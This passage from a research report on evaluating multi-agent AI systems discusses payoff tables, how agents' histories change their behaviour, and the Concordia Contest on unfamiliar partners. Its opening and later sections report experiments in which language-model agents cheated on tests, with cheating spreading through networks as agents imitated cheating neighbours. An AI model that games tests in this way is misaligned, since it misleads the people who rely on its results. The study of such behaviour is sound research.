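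Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 were always honest. When the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of unplanted agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. With an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of this size had cheated. At that rate, two or three of a network's 191 unplanted agents would cheat, compared with about 57 at 30%.

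Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12%, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

### Why the payoff table moves

In the studies of prices, words and cheating, experience changed how the agents behaved. The language models' weights stayed fixed in the experiments on words and cheating, but the text in front of each model changed. Some agents recalled earlier meetings and others imitated what they saw, while the Q-learning programs updated their estimates of what each price would earn. The payoff between agents i and j is then no longer a single number M_ij. It depends on what each has experienced, so it is better written as

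M_ij(h_i, h_j),

where h_i and h_j are the two agents' histories. A table measured before the agents have any history contains one value from each entry's possible range. Completing that table accurately, or finding that it has low rank, doesn't reveal the other values. Replicator dynamics doesn't account for such changes either.

This also helps explain why El and colleagues' model works with so few interaction parameters. Their agents kept no record of past rounds, and each decision depended only on the agent's persona, the question and the latest messages, so the current opinions contained most of the information relevant to the next round.

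The failures in the disaster game have a partly different cause. When Qwen takes one seat in a group of Gemini players, the group fails mainly because two missing units can push the pool below the target. This would happen even if no agent changed its behavior, and a payoff tensor with higher-order terms could represent it.

### Treating adaptation as part of the agent

One reply is that the evaluator has defined the agents too narrowly. An agent can be a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do after every possible history. Tit-for-tat, for example, changes its moves during a game, but its average payoff against another policy over ten rounds is a fixed number. Luo and colleagues likewise treated a starting policy and its learning rule as one agent in their pricing tables. Under this definition the table stays fixed, because each entry already includes the changes in behavior.

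Flint and colleagues show that this can work very well. For each possible memory, they recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. Simulations using these stored probabilities closely matched groups in which the language models themselves made every choice. For large populations, let x_k be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

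where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting one in state j. The sum includes only meetings between two agents. Pairwise measurements are therefore enough to predict these large groups, provided the rows of the table stand for memories instead of models. In smaller groups chance still decides some outcomes, and the size at which it stops mattering ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000.

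Each remembered meeting has four possible results, because the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. An agent that remembers five meetings can therefore have 4⁵ = 1,024 different full memories, and one that remembers ten can have more than a million. Agents that remember conversations have far too many possible histories to test them all, so an evaluator has to guess which features of a history matter.

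Vaid's networks illustrate how that guess can go wrong. Suppose agents cheat 44% of the time if any of their six neighbors cheated in the last round, and 2% of the time otherwise. In a random network with one planted cheater and 64 honest agents, the expected share of the other agents that cheat is 3% in the first round, then 8%, 16% and 25%. The observed share went from 11% to 30%. The rule gets the final level roughly right, but this isn't a forecast because both rates come from the same networks. Its starting level is too low, which suggests that something else also influenced the agents. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, even though nobody had shown them a cheat. The rule leaves this out because it counts only cheating neighbors.

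If the agent is redefined as a learning rule, each entry in the payoff table also depends on how long the test lasts. When agents in the pricing study could see their rival's prices, the advantage of lasting partners had fallen to 0.15 by the end of training, with an interval that included zero. It was 0.52 at the same point when rivals' prices were hidden.

The history may also involve agents outside the pair. A pricing program that has spent thousands of rounds with one rival may treat a new one differently. When Arslan and colleagues paired trained agents with a rival other than their long-term partner and stopped further learning, profits fell by 0.18 on the same scale. Payoffs measured among agents that trained together can therefore be poor predictions for agents that have just met. The drop doesn't prove that the agents had adapted to one particular partner, since plain Q-learning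 programs trained with changing rivals lost about as much when they met strangers.

### Meeting unfamiliar partners

The Concordia Contest tested this last problem with language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 25 teams. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the surrounding program, which could add memory, calculations or planning. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the contest then tested them on 14 hidden scenarios with unfamiliar partners.

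The scenarios involved haggling, choosing a pub with friends, organizing a strike, forming an alliance between villages, and a reality show built from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some tests, the group consisted mostly of copies of the submitted agent, with a few outsiders. In others, the agent was a newcomer among partners with established ways of behaving. An agent can do well in one role and badly in the other, because maintaining cooperation among copies is a different task from working out the customs of strangers.

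The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score possible in each scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, perhaps because they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios and partners. The average is low partly because the agents used a small model from 2024, and stronger models might do much better. The drop between development and testing is a more general warning, because an evaluator who fits a payoff table to familiar partners can make the same mistake.

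Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. A need for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Models that predicted scores from these labels, the type of scenario and the agent's role did much better than a constant prediction. Persuasion was the main skill that separated the best agents from the baseline, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior.
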